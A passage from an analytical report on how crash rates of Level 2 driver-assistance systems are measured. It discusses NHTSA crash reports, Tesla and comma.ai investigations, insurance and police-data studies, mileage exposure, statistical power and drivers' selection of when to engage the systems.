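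The reports worked as a warning here even though they were late and incomplete. Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash seven months after it happened. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to underreporting. Missing reports would make a crash rate unreliable, but in this case they could at most delay someone noticing the pattern.

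NHTSA later demanded the denominator in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which covers Tesla's monthly mileage since July 2024, by model and by driving mode, including FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. NHTSA also asked which cars had an active FSD subscription. It had said it would handle mileage this way when it declined to add mileage to the General Order. The mileage request does not separate out driving in glare, fog or dust, so a crash rate calculated from it would depend on how often Teslas meet those conditions. The letter also covers only crashes with FSD engaged in the last 15 seconds before the crash, half the General Order's window, so the two crash counts will not match exactly.

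General Order reports played a smaller part in a second FSD investigation, into Teslas that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists them with complaints and media reports as the reasons for the investigation.

| | Complaints to NHTSA | General Order and media reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 44 | 14 | 58 |
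| Crashes | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| People injured | 5 | 18 | 23 |

Most of the incidents came from complaints because drivers also complain about near misses, which companies don't have to report. Most of the crashes came from General Order reports, six of which described a Tesla driving into an intersection against a red light and colliding with other vehicles. Several incidents had happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. An engineer can test the car at such an intersection, which helps an investigation more than a crash rate does. NHTSA says Tesla has since acted to address the problem there.

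Fleet size matters when investigators judge how unusual a cluster of crashes is. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into comma.ai, a company that sells devices which add driver assistance to existing cars. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that five cars had run into stopped or slow vehicles in their lane. The agency learned of the crashes from General Order reports, a complaint and contact with police. Five crashes among about 30,000 devices is one per 6,000, whereas the nine FSD crashes in poor visibility come to one per 356,000 cars. This sixtyfold gap helps explain why five crashes at a small company can deserve attention, but it does not measure relative safety, because the two inquiries concern different kinds of crashes over different periods.

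An outsider could not have found this cluster from the public file alone. Lambert located only four of the five reports there. In the report on a fatal crash in Louisiana, comma.ai stated that the device appeared to be running third-party software, a detail that a simple count by manufacturer would miss.

### Monitoring and evaluation

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that monitoring a system and comparing it with others are different measurement tasks. Data that are accurate and useful for one can be invalid for the other. A false alarm in monitoring takes some of an investigator's time, but in a comparison it counts against a manufacturer. A rule that brings in more allegations about one company than another also biases the comparison.

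Lin and colleagues describe four ways in which a comparison built on monitoring data can go wrong: the recorded event may not represent the ability in question, the opportunities for it to occur may be unknown, the systems may operate in different conditions, and the companies may differ in what they record. They want an "evaluation contract" that states the assumptions behind a comparison before anyone makes it. For the claim that one Level 2 system is safer than another on freeways, the contract would have to define a crash, specify engaged freeway miles as the exposure, match traffic and weather, and show that both manufacturers detect about the same share of their crashes. The General Order defines a crash, but its files cannot meet the other conditions without outside data.

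The paper offers no new data and no way to calculate how far a result is off when one of its assumptions fails. Its distinction can also sound more absolute than it is. Teoh and colleagues used General Order reports to evaluate Waymo after adding mileage and screening the narratives. NHTSA's purpose in collecting the reports did not prevent this, because the researchers could supply the missing information.

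Monitoring also involves some comparison, since NHTSA has to choose which clusters to investigate. It can use vehicle counts to make a rough choice because it can close an investigation if it finds nothing. A published ranking of manufacturers is not followed by a step that would correct it.

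## Studies that measure exposure by other means

Researchers can avoid the General Order files altogether by taking crashes from one source and driving from another. They have four main designs to choose from:

| Design | Numerator | Denominator | Equipped or engaged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle identification numbers matched to police files | Police-reported crashes that the system might prevent | Police-reported crashes that it should not affect, or miles | Equipped |
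| Insurance claims | Claims of each type | Insured vehicle years | Equipped |
| Pooled manufacturer mileage | Police-reported crashes | Miles from odometer readings | Equipped |
| Instrumented cars | Crashes or hard braking that the cars record | Miles with the system on and off | Engaged |

In the matching design, researchers use vehicle identification numbers (VINs) to match a manufacturer's list of each car's factory-installed features to state police crash files. Police record a crash whether or not the car can send an alert, so they should detect about the same share of crashes for cars with and without the system. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2026) used this design to match about 12 million General Motors vehicles to more than 700,000 crashes in 18 states. Instead of mileage, it used crashes in which the car was hit from behind as a proxy for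 the amount of driving, a method called quasi-induced exposure.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the insurance research group affiliated with IIHS, counts claims per insured vehicle year, which is one car insured for one year. Its March 2026 study of Mazdas compared claim rates for six bundles of features and four stand-alone systems (Claims Journal, *HLDI*, 2026).

### The IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars

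HLDI studied two Level 2 systems in 2021, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and BMW's Driving Assistant Plus. According to IIHS (2024), Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking (AEB) had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without it, and BMWs and Minis with AEB had 13 percent fewer. Adding Level 2 brought no further significant reduction in either group. But claims data don't include the type of road, so a benefit on freeways could have been too small to detect among the many claims for low-speed collisions.

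Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for such a benefit by counting only the crashes that Level 2 might plausibly prevent. She matched model year 2017–2019 Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs and Minis to police-reported crashes in 17 states, and kept those in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane. For the denominator, HLDI estimated miles driven. It used odometer readings from the vehicle-history company CARFAX to calculate the average miles per day for each type of car and driver, then multiplied by the number of days insured.

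Cicchino's most important choice was to compare Level 2 cars with cars that had only the relevant crash-avoidance feature. Every Rogue with Level 2 also had AEB and lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when a car starts to drift. A comparison with Rogues that had neither would count any crashes those features prevented as a benefit of Level 2. She also adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex, and for BMWs, the model and two headlight features.

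She did not analyze BMW's rear-end crashes, because BMWs with adaptive cruise control or Level 2 had a better version of AEB. On some models, the basic version worked only up to 35 mph and the better one at any speed. That difference may also explain why HLDI had found 25 percent fewer property damage claims for BMWs with both AEB and adaptive cruise control.

The table gives the crash rates of Level 2 cars relative to those comparison cars, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Freeways here include all limited-access roads.

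| Crash type | Level 2 cars' freeway crashes | Rate on freeways | Rate on roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end | 73 | 26% lower (0 to 45%) | 43% lower (20 to 59%) |
| Rogue, lane departure | 69 | 25% lower (0 to 44%) | 31% lower (7 to 49%) |
| BMW, lane departure | 72 | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

In the freeway column, the crash rate is about a quarter lower for Rogues with ProPILOT than for those without it. The reduction was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely use ProPILOT and where its lane centering works only behind another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners must therefore have lowered the rate on slow roads, and it probably lowered the freeway rate too.

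Better headlights may partly explain why Rogues with ProPILOT had fewer crashes. Rogues of that age had poor-rated headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and those with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones. IIHS has found that headlights rated "acceptable" reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 percent compared with poor ones. That is too small to explain the whole difference, because Rogues with ProPILOT had 43 percent fewer lane departure crashes on freeways in the dark. Headlights should also matter less in rear-end crashes, where the driver can see the taillights ahead. Another possible explanation is that people who pay for an optional Level 2 system drive more carefully.

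The slow roads can serve as a rough control. Dividing the freeway rate ratio for rear-end crashes (0.74) by the one for slow roads (0.57) gives 1.30, so the rear-end crash rate of Level 2 cars on freeways was 30 percent higher than their record on slow roads would predict. But the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.0, which is consistent with either a modest benefit or a large harm.

A difference in where owners drive could hide a real benefit. Cicchino had each group's total miles but not its freeway miles. If ProPILOT owners did 40 percent of their driving on freeways and other Rogue owners did 30 percent, their cars would have about 45 percent fewer rear-end crashes per mile on freeways and a third fewer per mile on slow roads than the other Rogues. ProPILOT would then look useful. Nobody knows whether the two groups differed like this.

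Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that Level 2 prevents crashes, and IIHS president David Harkey called it "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". Cicchino's more cautious wording fits the data better, because the study included only around 70 freeway crashes of each type among Level 2 cars and could easily have missed a benefit. The systems were also early designs that Nissan and BMW have since replaced.

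The news release gives a misleading figure of 44 percent for the reduction in lane departure crashes among Rogues with ProPILOT, compared with Rogues without lane departure prevention. The rate ratio in the paper is 0.66, which is a reduction of 34 percent.

### Has later work changed the picture?

Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024), of the engineering consultancy Exponent, read the earlier evidence more favorably. Their review of crash studies of Level 2 systems, *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*, found that every statistically significant result pointed to lower risk. HLDI had found significant reductions in at least one type of claim for three of four systems (Tesla's, BMW's and Audi's).

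That is a fair objection to any claim that Level 2 has raised crash rates overall. It is weaker evidence of a benefit, because the comparison cars may have lacked other features besides Level 2. For BMW, there was no further reduction when the comparison cars also had AEB and adaptive cruise control. Lennox and colleagues applied Goodall's road adjustment to newer Tesla figures and found a significantly lower crash rate with Autopilot. They took those figures in May 2023, after Tesla's unexplained revision had made manual driving look worse.

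The large studies of 2025 and 2026 neither confirm nor refute Cicchino's result, because they concentrate on crash-avoidance features. The biggest come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data that the nonprofit MITRE analyzes. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) drew on 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million police-reported crashes. Cars with AEB had 49 percent fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The study has no Level 2 group, because it included lane centering only in cars that also had lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance, and adaptive cruise control was not among its five features.

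PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) followed in November. Its main finding was that cars with AEB had up to 60 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. UMTRI found a similar reduction, 57 percent, for General Motors cars. For lane keeping assistance, it found a 14 percent reduction in single-vehicle road departures with injuries. It listed no result for Super Cruise. These findings make Cicchino's choice of comparison group look even more important, because AEB alone has a large effect and nearly every new Level 2 car has it.

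### The PARTS mileage study

In June 2025, PARTS tried using actual mileage. Its *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* covers 8.6 million vehicles from nine carmakers, each of which supplied data on one small SUV model and one pickup model from model years 2018 to 2023. Some carmakers collected odometer readings wirelessly, some had dealers record them at service visits, and two did both.

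The readings came at irregular intervals, so MITRE estimated each car's mileage at the end of every calendar year. If a car showed 10,000 miles on October 1 and 14,000 on April 1, its year-end figure would be about 12,000. When tested on known readings, this method was usually off by less than 500 miles, even with readings up to two years apart. Estimates that projected forward from a car's last reading were much less accurate and tended to be too high.

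MITRE then matched the cars to police reports from 16 states. About 280,000 vehicles in crashes had usable mileage, or 44 percent of the crash-involved vehicles of those models in those states. It calculated crash rates per mile for cars with and without each feature, and checked them against quasi-induced exposure:

| Feature and crash type | Reduction by mileage | Reduction by quasi-induced exposure |
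|---|---|---|
| AEB, running into the vehicle ahead | 50% (47 to 53%) | 48% (44 to 51%) |
| Active lane systems, single-vehicle road departure | 13% (25% increase to 40% reduction) | 15% (3 to 26%) |

The close agreement on AEB is reassuring for the many studies that have no mileage data. Those studies rely on the assumption that AEB does not change how often a car is hit from behind, which MITRE could also test. Cars with AEB were hit from behind 6 percent less often per mile. If AEB halved the crashes in which a car strikes another and also reduced these control crashes by 6 percent, quasi-induced exposure would understate the benefit only slightly, giving a 47 percent reduction (1 − 0.50 / 0.94) instead of 50. The 6 percent difference may not be an effect of AEB, because MITRE could not adjust for drivers' age or sex, the weather or the type of road.

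The PARTS study does not measure Level 2 in use. Its "active lane systems" group combines cars that have lane centering with cars that only have lane keeping assistance, and it did not assess adaptive cruise control. It also had no data on whether a feature was on at the time of the crash. PARTS names data on miles driven with features available and engaged as a key improvement for future work. The study does show that nine carmakers can pool mileage without sharing details of individual trips, and that a mileage reading every few months is good enough for many purposes.

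### How many cars have Level 2?

Researchers with a manufacturer's VIN list know which cars have Level 2 systems. Other researchers have to estimate the share of cars that do, because neither the VIN itself nor state registration records show whether a car has one.

Goodall describes how HLDI reached its figure of 4 percent of the US fleet in 2022. HLDI matches a list of each model's standard and optional features to registered vehicles. Standard features are easy to count. For optional ones, some manufacturers give HLDI samples of VINs showing which cars have the feature, and HLDI uses a statistical model to extend those samples to other cars based on size, class, price and model year.

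Goodall made his own estimates of the share of cars with each feature by assuming that new features spread at similar speeds. Among 2021 models in fatal crashes, 23 percent had lane centering as standard and 2 percent offered it as an option. Electronic stability control, an older technology that helps prevent skids, had been standard on 18 percent of 2003 models and optional on 13 percent. He therefore used the share of all cars with stability control in 2004, 8 percent, as his estimate for lane centering in 2022. A similar comparison gave 16 percent for adaptive cruise control.

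A Level 2 car needs both functions, so the share of Level 2 cars can't exceed the share with lane centering. Even so, Goodall's 8 percent is twice HLDI's 4 percent. Dividing the same crashes by 8 percent of the fleet instead of 4 halves the crash rate per equipped car. Goodall's method is rougher, because the percentages match only loosely and carmakers may promote one technology harder than another.

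Goodall found that HLDI's 2018 forecasts for 2022 were highly accurate, but he compared them with HLDI's own later estimates. An error in the assumed share of buyers choosing an option could affect both the forecasts and the later estimates and go unnoticed.

The fleet is also changing quickly. HLDI predicted that the share of registered vehicles with adaptive cruise control and lane centering would rise by 15 percentage points between 2022 and 2027, to about 19 percent if the 2022 figure is right. The share is much higher among new cars, but older cars stay on the road for many years.

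### Why a useful system can look useless

Comparing equipped cars with unequipped ones dilutes any effect of Level 2, because equipped cars are driven mostly with the system off. Suppose drivers use it for 10 percent of their miles, it cuts the crash risk on those miles by 20 percent, and the risk is otherwise the same on every mile. If a group of unequipped cars has 1,000 crashes, an equipped group with the same mileage would have 900 on its manual miles and 80 on its engaged miles, for a total reduction of only 2 percent.

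In general,

reduction among equipped cars = share of miles engaged × reduction while engaged

To tell a 2 percent difference from chance, a study needs a very large number of crashes. If the unequipped group has n crashes, the expected difference is 0.02n and its standard error is √(1.98n). The 95 percent interval around it excludes zero when

0.02n > 1.96 × √(1.98n)

which requires n to be about 19,000. Each group must therefore have about 19,000 crashes. Even then, the observed difference will fall short of 2 percent about half the time, so the study has only an even chance of a significant result. An 80 percent chance would take roughly 39,000 crashes in each group.

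The requirement drops quickly as people use the system more. The rows below keep the 20 percent reduction while engaged:

| Share of miles engaged | Reduction among equipped cars | Crashes needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 76,000 |
| 10% | 2% | 19,000 |
| 20% | 4% | 4,700 |
| 40% | 8% | 1,200 |
| 100% | 20% | 170 |

Ten percent is a realistic figure. Cicchino cites a study in which drivers used one version of Volvo's system for an average of 8 percent of their miles on limited-access roads and another version for 20 percent. Individual drivers ranged from 0.2 to 65 percent. The share of all miles would be lower.

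However, assuming equal risk overstates how many crashes the system could affect. In 2021, interstates carried 26 percent of US mileage but had only 10 percent of crashes. If drivers use the system only on interstates, the 10 percent of miles they drive with it would normally produce about 4 percent of their crashes. Reducing those crashes by 20 percent would lower the total by 0.8 percent, and detecting that change would take about 130,000 crashes in each group. Studying only freeway crashes, as Cicchino did, means the system is on for a larger share of the driving studied, but it leaves far fewer crashes.

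In *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System*, Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022) studied Super Cruise, which drivers used for about 18 percent of their miles on compatible motorways. They estimated that a study would need 4,951 crashes in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a system that cuts crashes by 20 percent while engaged, if drivers used it for 20 percent of their miles and half the fleet had it.

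That figure looks too low because it is based on equipped cars' share of crashes falling from 50 to 48 percent. If equipped cars crash 4 percent less than an equal number of unequipped cars, their share would fall only to 0.96 / 1.96, or 49 percent. Detecting this smaller change would take about 18,800 crashes, nearly four times as many.

PARTS has enough data to reach such numbers, with 2.1 million vehicles in relevant crashes. Random error would then be small, but other errors would not. In the mileage study, cars with AEB were hit from behind 6 percent less often, and it is unknown how much of that difference comes from drivers and roads. Adding more crashes to the data would not remove a difference like this, which is three times the size of the effect in the example.

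### Joining engaged miles to crash records

Counting only the miles driven with the system on would avoid the dilution. Researchers would match cars to police reports, use each car's data to determine whether the system was on before the crash, and divide the number of crashes with it on by the miles driven with it on. The police reports would also include crashes the manufacturer didn't know about.

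Leslie and colleagues tried, on a small scale, to check whether Super Cruise was on when cars crashed. They found 276 relevant crashes on roads where Super Cruise works, but only 18 involved a car that had it, and 11 of those were of a type that the system might affect. General Motors checked its wireless data for the 11 crashes and found no trip at the reported time for three of them. Super Cruise had been on at or around the time of only one of the other eight.

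One in eight is 12.5 percent, compared with the 18 percent of miles that people drove with the system on. Comparing the odds gives the crash rate with Super Cruise on, relative to driving with it off:

(1 / 7) / (0.18 / 0.82) = 0.65

The system's estimated effect is a 35 percent reduction in risk, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.01 to about 5, so the data are consistent with anything from preventing nearly every crash to multiplying the risk by five. Leslie and colleagues rightly reported no evidence of a difference in either direction.

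A later study included far more driving but had no crashes to count. In *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues followed 5,829 customers' cars with Super Cruise for ten months. The cars drove 2.8 million miles with the system on and sent no automatic crash alerts in those miles. At the rate for manually driven Teslas on highways, 0.213 major collisions per million miles, the expected number over that distance is only 0.6. A system that made no difference to the crash rate would therefore have had a better than even chance of the same result.

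The team had no crashes to count, so they used hard braking as a substitute. They compared 105,748 drives with Super Cruise on or off, matched by car, stretch of road, time of day and type of weekday. In typical free-flowing traffic, hard braking was 37 percent less frequent with the system on. It is uncertain whether less hard braking means fewer crashes. In both fatal Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated, the cars did not brake before impact, so a count of hard braking would have missed them.

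The same data show why engaged miles would not settle the matter even with plenty of crashes. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they tend to choose easy conditions:

| Condition | Odds of using Super Cruise |
|---|---|
| Fully free-flowing traffic, compared with half free-flowing | 2.10 times as high |
| Outside urban areas, compared with fully urban | 2.02 times as high |
| No rain, compared with medium rain | 1.67 times as high |
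| Night, compared with day | 1.67 times as high |

Choices of this kind could make a system that has no effect on crashes appear to reduce them. Suppose that a stretch of freeway has three times as many crashes per mile in heavy traffic as in light traffic, and that the system changes neither rate. Suppose also that light traffic accounts for 76 percent of engaged miles and 60 percent of manual miles, an odds ratio of about 2.1. If the rate in light traffic is 1, the overall rate is 1.48 with the system on and 1.80 with it off, so the system appears to cut the crash rate by 18 percent.

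Adjusting for road type would not help in this case because all the driving is on the same road. Researchers could also match by traffic, rain and time of day if the cars recorded them. They could not easily match by how tired the driver was, or whether the driver had just seen something worrying ahead and taken over. Night driving could cause an error in the opposite direction, because drivers use Super Cruise more at night, when tiredness and poor visibility may raise the risk.

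A manufacturer could enable the system in a random half of otherwise identical cars and compare all crashes in the two halves, including those with the system off. This would prevent drivers' choices about when to use the system from biasing the comparison. The measured effect would again be diluted by miles driven with the system off, because the manufacturer can assign only the system's availability, not its use. With 19,000 crashes in each half, a measured reduction of 2 percent would have a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 4 percent. Dividing by the 10 percent of miles driven with the system on gives an estimated 20 percent reduction while it is engaged, with an interval from about 0 to 40 percent.
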